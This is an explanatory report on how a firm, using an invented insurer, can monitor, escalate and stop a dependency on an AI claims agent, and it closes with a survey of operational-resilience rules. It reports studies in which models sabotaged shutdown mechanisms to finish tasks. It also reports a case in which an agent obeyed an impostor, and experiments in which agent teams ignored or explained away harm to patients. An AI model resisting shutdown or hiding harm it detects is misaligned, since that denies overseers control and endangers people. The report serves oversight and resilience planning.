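Automated tests with fixed questions can detect a changed model quickly. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends a model 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into numbers and measures how far they have moved from an earlier set. The monitor adds up evidence over successive rounds and raises an alert when the total passes a threshold, so one odd result isn't enough to trigger it.

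When Leshin and colleagues changed a model's family, version, compression or serving software in a trial, the monitor detected the change in the next round. It took 18 rounds to detect a slight change to the setting that controls randomness. Among live services, one company's version of the model Kimi K2 triggered an alert in nearly every round in November 2025, while the developer's own version stayed stable. In another case, the provider confirmed that the cause was a move to different hardware after a machine failed.

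The hourly test by Chauvin and colleagues needs a provider that returns probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only the answers. It looks for questions on which a model is almost evenly split between two answers, because even a tiny change to the model will shift which answer it gives more often. It costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods.

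These tests can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has got worse at settling claims. When they detect a change, the insurer should therefore run its own reference cases and escalate the dependency only if the results are bad.

Even a model's developer can miss a decline in quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of them at first and 16% in the worst hour, more than three weeks later. Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users noticed it, but their complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones.

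In a similar case, three changes to Anthropic's coding products between 4 March and 16 April 2026 made them worse, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One was a bug that made Claude discard its earlier reasoning at every step, and it got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Another was an instruction to keep answers short, which passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. By then, an AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", Fortune (2026) reported.

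Both incidents suggest that a firm should treat complaints as a signal alongside its own tests. They also show that a sample can easily miss a fault that affects few cases. If a firm checks 200 claims a day, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would appear in fewer than two of them on average, while a fault affecting 16% would appear in about 32. It makes sense to sample rare or risky claim types, such as water damage, separately.

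### Setting a threshold

Suppose handlers check 200 of the agent's 1,000 settlements each day and normally find errors in 2% of them. They should expect four errors a day, but by chance they will find one on some days and seven on others. If errors occur independently, the chance of finding at least k errors in n checks is:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here p is the true error rate and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. With 200 checks a day and a 2% error rate, the handlers would find nine or more errors on 2% of days, so an alert set at nine would go off falsely about seven times a year. If the error rate rose to 5%, the alert would go off on 67% of days, so it would take a day and a half on average to catch the problem.

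Moving the threshold trades false alerts against delay:

| Alert at | False alerts a year | Chance of an alert each day at 3% errors | At 5% errors | Average wait at 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 errors | 40 | 39% | 88% | 1.1 days |
| 9 errors | 7 | 15% | 67% | 1.5 days |
| 11 errors | 1 | 4% | 42% | 2.4 days |

Raising the threshold from nine to 11 saves about six false alerts a year. It also delays discovery of a 5% error rate by 0.9 days, during which the agent makes about 27 more wrong settlements than usual. If such a problem occurs twice a year, two out of nine alerts are real at the lower threshold and two out of three at the higher one. The better threshold depends on how much a wrong settlement costs compared with a wasted investigation.

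None of these daily thresholds is good at catching a rise in the error rate to 3%, even though that means 10 more wrong settlements every day. Counting errors over a week works better. In 1,400 checks, the handlers would expect 28 errors at the normal rate and 42 at the higher rate. An alert at 40 errors would go off falsely in about 2% of normal weeks and catch the rise in nearly two-thirds of weeks at the higher rate.

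Real errors also come in clusters. A storm can bring hundreds of similar claims, and if the agent misjudges one of them, it will probably misjudge others. False alerts will then be more common than the table suggests, so the insurer should first test the threshold on a few months of its own records.

Chauvin and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by reporting a change only when the shift was both large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. The first condition filters out tiny shifts, and the second allows for endpoints that always fluctuate a lot.

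### Fast and slow alerts

An alert based on a daily count reacts too slowly if the agent suddenly gets everything wrong. Site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for running large online services, has a method for catching both sudden and gradual failures.

A service's error budget is the number of failures it can have and still meet its target. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days, the budget is the other 0.1%. The burn rate is how fast failures use up the budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three days.

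Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (service level objectives, or reliability targets) explains why simpler rules fail. If engineers get an alert whenever failures exceed 0.1% over ten minutes, they could receive 144 alerts a day and still meet the target. Requiring ten minutes of continuous trouble before alerting is no better. A service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten would never trigger an alert, though each outage uses up almost 12% of the failures the target allows in a month.

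The insurer would make the same mistake if it waited for nine errors on three days running. At a 5% error rate, that would take a week on average instead of a day and a half.

Google recommends watching several periods at once. The table applies its starting values to the insurer, assuming a target of 97% correct settlements:

| Period | Burn rate | Share of the 30-day budget used | Error rate for Google's 99.9% target | Error rate for the insurer's 97% target | Response |
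|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 2% | 1.44% | 43% | Call someone now |
| 6 hours | 6 | 5% | 0.6% | 18% | Call someone now |
| 3 days | 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 3% | Deal with it in working hours |

The insurer settles 30,000 claims in 30 days, so its 3% limit gives it a budget of 900 wrong settlements. If the agent started getting half its claims wrong, the one-hour alert could catch it the same morning, as long as people check claims as they come in. A rise to 5% would set off only the three-day alert. In 600 checks, the handlers would then find 30 errors on average, and almost always more than the 18 that the limit allows. At the normal error rate of 2%, they would find more than 18 by chance about 4% of the time.

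Google adds a shorter period to each rule, a twelfth as long as the main one, to avoid alerts about problems that have already ended. The one-hour alert goes off only if the last five minutes also had too many errors, so it stops five minutes after the errors do instead of an hour later. SoundCloud's *Alerting on SLOs like Pros* describes how the music company adopted error budgets to avoid calling its engineers too often.

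The insurer can't copy this refinement because it checks only 200 claims a day, less than one every five minutes. Google warns that services with few requests need a different approach, since a single error can look like a major failure. It suggests combining related services or generating artificial requests. Reference cases can serve as artificial requests, but the insurer should score them separately because, as Google points out, their successes can otherwise hide the failures of real requests.

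### Raising and clearing an alert

An alert flaps when it switches on and off repeatedly. This happens easily when the same threshold both raises and clears it. Suppose the insurer's alert starts at nine errors and ends when the count falls below nine. If the true error rate is 5%, the count will be below nine on a third of days, so the alert will soon clear although nobody has fixed anything, then return a day or two later.

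Separate thresholds for raising and clearing the alert prevent this. The insurer could raise the alert at nine errors and clear it only after two days in a row with five or fewer. If the error rate were still 5%, the alert would take about nine months on average to clear by chance. Once the rate was back to 2%, it would clear in about three days.

The drawback is that some alerts stay open for a few days after the problem has gone. This is usually acceptable for a dependency because management needs time to investigate the cause anyway.

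### Alert fatigue

Alerts that are each reasonable on their own may add up to too many. If the insurer tracked 20 independent measures, each with a 2% chance of a false alert per day, it would have at least one false alert on about a third of days.

The most evidence on how people respond to frequent alerts comes from health care. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in New York whose software had shown them about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug warnings. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the warnings.

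Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each extra reminder per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. But clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline over time. The number and repetitiveness of the reminders seem to have put clinicians off, not a general weariness with them.

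The study compared clinicians without changing what they saw, so it can't prove that the reminders caused the difference. It also doesn't show how often clinicians were right to ignore a reminder. One result was in the opposite direction, with clinicians who got more drug warnings accepting more of the reminders.

Later reviews mostly find that too many alerts do harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift reported being less vigilant than those with fewer than ten. That finding rests partly on the nurses' own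 accounts.

Clinicians in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also described dismissing alerts that arrived at the wrong moment or didn't fit their role. A doctor who opens a patient's record for one purpose is unlikely to stop and respond to an alert about something else.

The numbers from nurses who get 20 alerts a shift don't apply to managers who get three a week, but the finding about repeats probably does. An open alert should stay a single item, with new evidence added to it, rather than arrive again every morning. It also makes sense to send management only the alerts that need its authority and leave the rest with the agent's owner. Tiered alerts of this kind have worked in individual hospitals, but the evidence for them is still limited.

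### The insurer's triggers

The table lists these triggers for the invented insurer's claims agent. The thresholds are illustrative, and another firm would need its own. They are separate from the legal thresholds for reporting an incident to a regulator.

| Family | Escalate the dependency when | Basis of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Growing reliance | The agent's share of claims is five points above the level management last approved | Judgement |
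| Growing reliance | Another important service starts to use its output, or anyone raises its payment limit | Judgement |
| Growing reliance | Reviewers miss more than two of 20 planted errors | Judgement |
| Weakening fallback | The time to breach is shorter than the time to restore | Arithmetic |
| Weakening fallback | A removal test fails or is 30 days overdue | Judgement |
| Falling quality | Handlers find nine errors in a day's 200 checks; clear after two days with five or fewer | Arithmetic, from an assumed normal rate |
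| Falling quality | Handlers find more than 18 errors in three days' 600 checks | Google's starting values, adapted |
| Provider event | The notice left is less than twice the time needed to switch | Judgement |
| Provider event | The model changes and results on reference cases get worse | Experiments on detecting changes; judgement on how much worse |
| Concentration | The fallback relies on the same model or host as the agent | Reasoning: one fault can stop both |
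| Concentration | A third important service relies on the same model | Judgement |
| Gap in the map | A Tier 1 link has no owner for five working days, or a human check is 30 days overdue | Judgement |

Three of these triggers would go off immediately. The insurer reaches its tolerance before it can replace the model, it has never tested whether staff can clear 400 claims a day, and its invoice reader uses the same model as the agent. This will be common when a firm first adopts triggers, and it isn't a reason to loosen them.

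The arithmetic correctly gives the number of false alerts a threshold will produce, but it can't determine how many wrong settlements customers should have to bear. The calculated time to breach is only as accurate as the estimate of 400 claims a day. Google calls its values starting points, and they come from long experience with online services, where software can detect a failed request immediately.

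No better evidence exists for most other rows. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), produced for the US standards agency NIST, drew on 87 papers and workshops with about 200 outside experts. It concluded that validated methods and best practices were still at an early stage and listed how often to monitor among the open questions.

A firm can test its proposed triggers on last year's records rather than guess at thresholds. It can count how often each trigger would have gone off and ask the process owners which of those occasions deserved a manager's time. A threshold is too low if the trigger would have gone off 30 times and only one of those occasions mattered. If a trigger would have missed an incident that everyone remembers, its threshold is too high or the firm is measuring the wrong thing.

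## Who receives an escalation and what they can decide

An escalation has to reach someone who can make the decision it calls for. Three of the insurer's triggers would go off on the day it adopted them, although its agent is working well. The claims manager could respond by ordering a removal test, but probably couldn't hire handlers, sign a contract with a second AI supplier or let the backlog grow past the tolerance.

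### Five levels and two clocks

A suspected fault needs an answer within hours, because the agent keeps settling claims while people deliberate. A weakening fallback can wait for weeks. The insurer could therefore give each level two deadlines. The times below are a proposal, and another firm would fit them to its own tolerance:

| Level | What this person must know | Time to answer a suspected fault | Time to answer a growing risk |
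|---|---|---|---|
| Process owner (claims manager) | Which trigger went off, the reading, and some example cases | 1 hour | 5 working days |
| Service owner (director of claims) | How many policyholders it affects, and the time left before a breach | 3 more hours | 5 more working days |
| Executive (chief operating officer) | The options, their costs, and the resilience team's view | 4 more hours | 10 more working days |
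| Board | Any breach, and every Tier 1 dependency that an executive has accepted | Told within a day | Told at the next meeting |

The fifth level, the risk or resilience function, works alongside the others. It receives every escalation at the same time as the process owner and passes it up if nobody answers. Shelby would make this function and its accountable senior manager responsible for AI dependencies, instead of an AI ethics or model-risk committee.

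In a small firm, one person may fill several of these roles. Even then, someone other than the process owner should check whether a trigger has been met, because the owner could prevent an escalation by deciding that it hasn't.

If none of the three managers responds to a suspected fault, eight hours pass and the agent settles about 330 more claims. The insurer needs to agree in advance what happens then, because if everything continues by default, a manager can approve a dependency by ignoring an email. A sensible default is for the head of resilience to withdraw the agent's right to pay, which limits the damage while the agent continues to draft settlements. For a growing risk, the default could be to freeze any new use of the agent.

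People below these levels also need a way to escalate, since a claims handler may notice strange payments before they set off any trigger. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how California divided shutdown authority in its refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. The insurer could let any handler recommend a stop and require the manager on duty to answer within an hour.

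### The decisions available

Whoever receives the escalation has six main choices, and can combine them:

| Decision | When it fits | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the dependency for a fixed period | The firm can bear the loss, or a repair is under way | Time to breach, cost of the alternatives, an expiry date and the name of the person accepting |
| Cap its growth | The agent works well but the fallback is falling behind | The agent's share now and when last approved, and who will do the extra work |
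| Rebuild the fallback | A removal test has failed | The test result, training time and cost |
| Add a second provider | The main danger is losing the supplier | Results on reference cases, a timed switch, and proof that the two don't share a host |
| Reduce the agent's authority | Its quality is in doubt but people can check its work | Error rates by type of claim, and the time each check takes |
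| Stop the agent | Running it probably does more harm than stopping it | Signs of a fault, the likely harm either way, and a tested way to stop |

Accepting a dependency is a legitimate decision. Shelby uses a payment-screening example to argue that a firm with an irreducible dependency in a critical service must either accept it explicitly or pay to make it degradable. But an acceptance without an end date easily becomes permanent, as the agent's £2,000 payment limit did. It also helps to attach conditions, as the Pentagon did when it required a risk-reduction plan from any unit seeking an exemption. The insurer's chief operating officer might accept the claims agent for 90 days, on condition that the claims manager runs a regional removal test within 30 days and finds an invoice reader that uses a different model.

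Capping the number of claims an agent handles can create a backlog even when the agent runs perfectly. If claims rose from 1,200 to 1,500 a day and the agent could take no more than 1,000, staff would receive 500 a day but could clear only 400. The backlog would reach the tolerance after 24 days.

Reducing the agent's authority is often the best response to a suspected fault, but its cost depends on how long people take to check each settlement. The insurer's staff can clear 400 claims a day, at 24 minutes each. Their usual 200 claims take half their time, which leaves 80 working hours a day for checking the agent's 1,000 settlements:

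| Time per check | Settlements checked a day | Settlements left waiting a day | Time to breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 960 | 40 | 60 days |
| 10 minutes | 480 | 520 | 4.6 days |
| 24 minutes, as long as settling the claim | 200 | 800 | 3 days |

The insurer could keep a distrusted agent at work for two months if each check takes five minutes, but if each takes 24 minutes, it gains nothing over switching the agent off. Before relying on quick checks, the executive should ask how many planted errors the checkers catch at that speed.

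A partial reduction may be enough. If 300 of the agent's daily claims are for more than £500, lowering its payment limit to £500 would leave staff 300 claims to check, which would take 50 of the 80 hours at ten minutes each. The agent could still make mistakes unsupervised, but none would cost more than £500. Either arrangement needs a payment queue, which the insurer lacks and couldn't build in an afternoon.

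### Why the owner of a service waits

The director of claims has good reason to put off a stop. Suppose each delayed claim costs the insurer £20 in complaints and compensation. Stopping the agent delays 800 claims a day, at a cost of £16,000. Suppose also that the suspected fault, if it is real, overpays each of the agent's 1,000 daily claims by £100. Stopping is then worthwhile if:

p > S/H

Here p is the probability that the fault is real, S is the daily cost of stopping the agent and H is the daily harm from a real fault. For the insurer, S/H is £16,000/£100,000, so it should stop the agent once it thinks a fault is more than 16% likely. If its staff could clear 1,000 claims a day without the agent, a stop would delay only 200 claims, and the threshold would fall to 4%. A firm that lets its fallback shrink therefore needs stronger evidence before stopping the agent makes sense, and it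 usually has to gather that evidence while the fault continues.

The director's own threshold may be even higher. Complaints about late claims reach the director the same week, while overpayments may appear months later in the finance department's figures. If the director counts only a quarter of the harm from overpayments, the threshold rises to 64%. This favours giving the decision to someone who answers for both costs, such as the chief operating officer. The calculation leaves out harm to policyholders that never becomes a cost to the insurer, and the real cost of a stop would jump once the backlog passed the tolerance.

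### Can dependence defeat formal authority?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of catastrophic risks. An organisation may keep the legal right to stop a system and physical access to it, yet its effective control weakens because it has no workable alternative and stopping becomes harder and harder. They suggest asking whether the organisation could reverse the delegation in practice.

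This argument is reasoning without supporting data. The Pentagon's removal of Claude partly supports it, since dependence slowed the order's execution but didn't prevent it. It helped that the order came from people far above the users. A claims director who both runs the service and decides whether to stop it would face no such pressure from above.

Other evidence suggests that people fail to stop things for reasons besides dependence. Perez cites an aviation finding that pilots abandon the landing and go around for another attempt in only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though they have the authority, the means and an explicit rule telling them to do so.

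Perez also had two language models from different laboratories code records of harm involving AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the usual obstacle in incidents involving agents was that nobody had the technical means. For economic and informational harms, the obstacle was more often that nobody had clear authority. Perez didn't sort the cases by how much anyone relied on the system, so we can't tell from them how often someone had both the means and the authority to stop it but hesitated because of dependence.

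Sienicki and Sienicki don't consider the loss of control inevitable. They say independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested transitions can make interruption cheaper. All three reduce S in the insurer's sum.

### When a sudden stop does harm

A serious objection to making agents easier to stop is that stopping can also hurt people. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where the running process controls heat and pressure, so cutting the power can cause the explosion or leak that the operator wanted to prevent. Plants therefore shut down in a set order. Under US workplace safety law, even a court order to halt a dangerous operation must let the employer do so "in a safe and orderly manner". On a smaller scale, an escalator's emergency stop can throw riders forward.

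Abruptly stopping an agent that directs ambulances or controls a water supply could be dangerous. A manager who hesitates to do so may be protecting the public rather than merely acting out of self-interest. The case against dependence still holds, though. If stopping an agent would endanger patients, the hospital has even more reason to prepare another way of working before the agent develops a fault.

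The reply also applies less to some services, such as the insurer's. When the insurer's agent stops, harm builds up over days as claims wait rather than immediately, so the insurer has time to put urgent cases first.

### A duty to keep a minimum service running

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a legal duty to keep essential services running during an AI stoppage. Rules for each sector would define the minimum they must provide, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. The organisations would not have to restore normal service. Perez says neither existing continuity law nor the new AI laws impose this duty.

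The duty would answer much of the objection about harmful stops, since a provider that could guarantee the minimum could switch off a suspect agent without endangering anyone. Suppose a regulator extended the duty to insurers and defined the minimum as paying people who can't live in their homes, about 150 claims a day. The insurer's staff could handle those claims indefinitely. After a seven-day stop, the insurer would have a backlog of 5,600 claims, more than twice the tolerance, but it would still have paid the people who can't live in their homes.

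The proposal has two weaknesses. A firm might treat the minimum as a target and cut staff until they can handle only 150 claims a day instead of 400. A firm with no fallback would also break the law by stopping its agent, which gives it another reason to keep a faulty one running. A regulator could reduce the second problem by testing fallbacks in normal times and penalising providers whose fallbacks fail, so that the penalty doesn't depend on the decision to stop. Perez presents the duty as a principle and doesn't estimate its cost, which could be large for a hospital that has to keep staff trained in work an agent normally does.

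### Agreeing the stop in advance

Managers who wait until an incident to discuss who may stop an agent will have to do so while customers are waiting and the cause is unknown. Perez recommends having an interruption plan in place before deployment that binds every party needed to stop the agent, because no one party controls the whole system. The insurer can revoke the agent's access to its payment system and shut down the server that runs the agent's program. Only the supplier can stop the model itself, and doing that wouldn't cancel payments the agent has already ordered.

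The plan should list the steps in order. If the insurer suspected overpayment, it would first revoke the agent's right to pay, then stop sending the agent new claims, cancel its scheduled tasks, save its logs and warn the finance and fraud teams. Cutting the power first could corrupt the logs that investigators need.

A stop can't recover money that has left the bank. Perez suggests delaying when some actions become final, for example by holding a transfer before it settles. If the insurer held the agent's payments for 24 hours, a stop would keep the last 1,000 from settling. Customers would wait a day longer for their money, so the insurer might hold only the larger payments.

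Staff also have to be able to verify an order to stop. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. In experiments Perez cites, covering 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, some models instead sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The rate of resistance was about 16% in more realistic tests. An agent should therefore be stopped by revoking its credentials through a mechanism it can't reach, rather than by relying on it to obey.

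Giving everyone the authority to stop something doesn't ensure that anyone will. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it. Riders had passed him without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little, but they suggest that it helps to tell people plainly, and more than once, that they are allowed to press the button.

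The plan should also settle who may restart the agent and on what evidence. After the June suspension, access to Anthropic's models returned in stages, once the company had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated way around its safeguards. The insurer could likewise let the repaired agent draft settlements for a week, then pay settlements of up to £500, and only then those of up to £2,000. Perez proposes that a government's emergency stop order expire after a short period unless officials renew it. Inside a firm, automatic expiry could restart a faulty agent, so setting a fixed date to review the stop is safer.

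### Agents that started other agents

Stopping one agent may leave others running. Suppose that after a storm the claims agent starts 40 helper agents to chase garages for invoices. If an engineer then stops the claims agent, the helpers may carry on emailing garages with nobody supervising them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists three controls for this:

- **Recursive shutdown:** an agent's stop signal also goes to every agent it started, and to any that those agents started.
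- **Limited lifespans:** each helper shuts down after a set time, such as an hour, even if the signal never reaches it.
- **Caps:** the platform limits how many helpers can run at once and how much they can do.

Each control is a backup for the others. A one-hour lifespan still allows 40 helpers to send many emails, so the cap matters when the signal fails. Permissions need the same care, because an agent that checks them only at the start of a task may keep using them after someone has withdrawn them.

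Recursive shutdown wouldn't stop the insurer's photo agent, because the claims agent uses it but didn't start it. The person ordering the shutdown would have to find the photo agent on the dependency map and decide separately whether it should keep running.

### Agents that are supposed to raise the alarm

When agents work in teams, a firm may expect them to report problems to each other or to a person. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested how well this works with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

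In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the others. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing an agent alone is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

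The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they did see that it missed patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, finding and trying to fix harm statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but only 16% of the gap in the news task, where the link was weak.

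They then tried changing how the team worked. The figures are average gains in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat for all agents | 13 | 4 |
| A written safety specification from the manager agent | 15 | 5 |
| One coding agent named as safety lead | 26 | 2 |
| Safety specification and safety lead together | 32 | 9 |
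| For comparison: a single agent doing everything | 24 | 12 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it, no matter who had written it. Naming a safety lead worked well for sepsis but barely at all for news, so the combination is the safer choice.

On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues told the coding agents to report any safety concern to the manager agent, which would decide what to do. This didn't close the gap, probably because an agent that never tests the whole system has nothing to report. In ordinary teams, at least one agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of sepsis runs and 7% of news runs. A firm that relied on these agents to report harm would have received no warning in most runs, and could have wrongly concluded that the system was safe.

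The insurer could name one agent to test complete settlements, from claim form to payment, against a written standard. Letting that agent rewrite the others, as the safety lead could, would create another powerful agent that someone may need to stop. The right to hold a payment and alert the manager on duty would probably be enough, though the researchers didn't test a role that narrow. They also studied only Claude models, on tasks designed to force a trade-off, so other teams of agents may behave better or worse. The insurer can test its own agents by planting a faulty settlement each month, with payment blocked, and checking whether a report reaches a person.

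## What regulators require

The invented insurer mapped its dependencies and tested its fallback by choice. A real, sizeable British insurer would have to do much of this by law, as would a bank in Germany or Australia. Regulators wrote most of these rules before companies used AI agents. The rules cover an agent as they would any other system that an important service relies on.

### Britain's operational resilience rules

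The UK's rules took effect on 31 March 2022. They bind banks, building societies, the largest investment firms and all but the smallest insurers. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises these firms' financial soundness, explains its rules in a supervisory statement that separates requirements from supervisors' expectations.

A firm must first draw up a fairly short list of its important business services. An internal function such as payroll can't be listed on its own, but the firm must account for it if a listed service depends on it. The authority gives the example of a trade that needs clearance from the risk management team. By the same logic, fraud screening is part of the claims service if the insurer's payments wait for it. The finance forecast is not part of that service, because the insurer can pay claims without it.

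The firm then sets an impact tolerance for each service, which must include a length of time. The insurer's limit of 2,400 waiting claims would not be enough on its own. It could add a limit of three days on settling fewer than half the normal number of claims. The tolerance also has to hold at peak times, such as after a storm, when the insurer would reach 2,400 waiting claims in little more than a day. Firms should set the tolerance without considering how likely a disruption is, so the insurer couldn't justify a looser limit by arguing that a model withdrawal is improbable.

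Mapping means documenting the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs, including those that suppliers provide. Firms should understand how far they rely on their suppliers' subcontractors, and they remain responsible if a supplier's failure causes them to exceed the tolerance. Firms may ask suppliers to share their maps but don't always have to.

The authority expects firms to review the list of services and the map at least once a year, or sooner after a significant change. The insurer would have to judge whether a new model version counts as a significant change. If it decided that new versions don't count, it could review its map once a year and still leave much of it out of date.

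Firms must also test regularly whether they can stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, which can draw on incidents in other sectors and countries. Since June 2026, it has been hard to call a 19-day model withdrawal implausible. The insurer reaches its tolerance in three days but needs at least five to replace its model. Because the transition period ended on 31 March 2025, it would now need a repair plan with dates. Supervisors may give it some time, because the authority accepts that rapid technological change can be a reason for falling short, though it is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as a reason.

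Firms that change their operations more often should test more often, which suggests frequent tests for processes that run on commercial AI models. Tests can be on paper, in simulation or on live systems, but they shouldn't create a material risk of disruption. So switching the agent off in one region, as the insurer plans, would be easier to defend than switching it off everywhere. Firms should also test scenarios in which they expect to fail. Their boards then have to judge whether that failure is acceptable and be able to explain their judgement to supervisors.

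The rules give firms some flexibility to stop a suspect agent. The authority recognises that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm can't be sure its data is accurate, and it doesn't want tolerances to force firms into inappropriate actions. A manager who stopped an agent that was overpaying claims could cite this position even if the resulting backlog exceeded the tolerance. The firm would still have to explain why it had so little fallback capacity.

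### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial businesses to be able to withstand and recover from technology disruptions, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. DORA's rules concern information and communication technology (ICT). Shelby argues that any AI system supporting a financial service is ICT and so falls under the whole framework.

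Firms must keep two related records. One is an inventory of the business functions that technology supports, the assets behind them and their dependencies. Firms must review it at least yearly, according to the provision reproduced in Naskar's *Article 8, Identification, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*. Springlex's *Article 8 Identification* shows that most firms must also review their risk scenarios at least yearly. The other is a register of contracts with technology suppliers. For critical or important functions, the register must also cover subcontractors that effectively underpin the service, so a bank that buys a document-reading tool may have to record the company whose model runs inside it.

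Firms must test their continuity plans for critical functions at least once a year and after substantial changes to the systems involved. They also need an exit strategy for suppliers that support these functions, meaning a workable way to move the work elsewhere or bring it in-house.

DORA is far more exact than the British rules about when a disruption becomes a matter for the authorities. An incident is "major" if it affects a critical service and passes at least two of these thresholds, given here in simplified form:

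| What the firm measures | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients affected | More than 10% of those using the service, or more than 100,000 |
| Transactions affected | More than 10% of the daily average |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or two hours' downtime for a critical function |
| Geography | Two or more EU countries |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |
| Reputation | For example, media coverage or repeated complaints |
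| Data | Damage to its availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality that harms the business |

A successful malicious intrusion into a critical service's systems counts as a major incident if it could lead to data losses, without having to meet a second threshold. The firm sends an initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

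Suppose an EU insurer has the same figures as the invented insurer, and its agent stops at 9 am on a Monday. At 11 am the outage passes two hours, and it affects far more than 10% of claims payments. If the insurer immediately classifies the incident as major, it must notify its authority by 3 pm. About 200 extra claims would be waiting by then, a twelfth of the tolerance. The authority would learn of the problem days before policyholders suffered intolerable harm.

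These rules fit silent degradation less well. DORA defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A crash or hack of an agent fits that definition, but a gradual decline in how well it judges water damage may not. The reporting deadlines also start only once somebody notices the problem.

### Australia and Singapore

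The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's standard CPS 230 has applied to banks, insurers and pension funds since July 2025. An insurer must treat claims processing as a critical operation unless it can justify leaving it out. For each critical operation, a firm sets three limits: the longest disruption it could tolerate, the most data it could lose, and the minimum service it must provide while using other arrangements. The third limit is particularly useful for AI dependencies because the firm must put a number on its fallback. The invented insurer would have to set a figure, such as 400 claims a day, and show that its staff could process that many.

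CPS 230 also requires firms to keep a register of important suppliers, submit it to the regulator every year, and have a policy for managing the risks from those suppliers' own suppliers.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore's binding technology rules allow banks and insurers no more than four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12 months for each critical system. A system is critical if its failure would significantly disrupt the business or its service to customers. If a firm treated its agent as a critical system and had no other model ready, one outage like Grok's on 3 September could use up nearly the whole 12-month allowance.

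The authority's guidance on AI is less strict. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines for all financial institutions, which explicitly cover AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Because they include reliance, the guidelines are closer to dependency mapping than most AI rules are. Guidelines of this kind aren't law, but the authority can consider how well a firm follows them when assessing it.

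Singapore also has a voluntary framework for any organisation that deploys AI agents, including those outside finance. The Infocomm Media Development Authority published it in January 2026. It recommends limiting what agents can do, making named people accountable for them, and testing and monitoring them.

| | UK | EU | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on disruption | The firm sets it and must include time | The firm sets its own recovery targets | The firm sets limits on time, data loss and minimum service | Four hours a year for each critical system |
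| Longest gap between reviews | One year, for services and the map | One year, for the inventory | One year, for the continuity plan | One year, for critical services and their dependencies |
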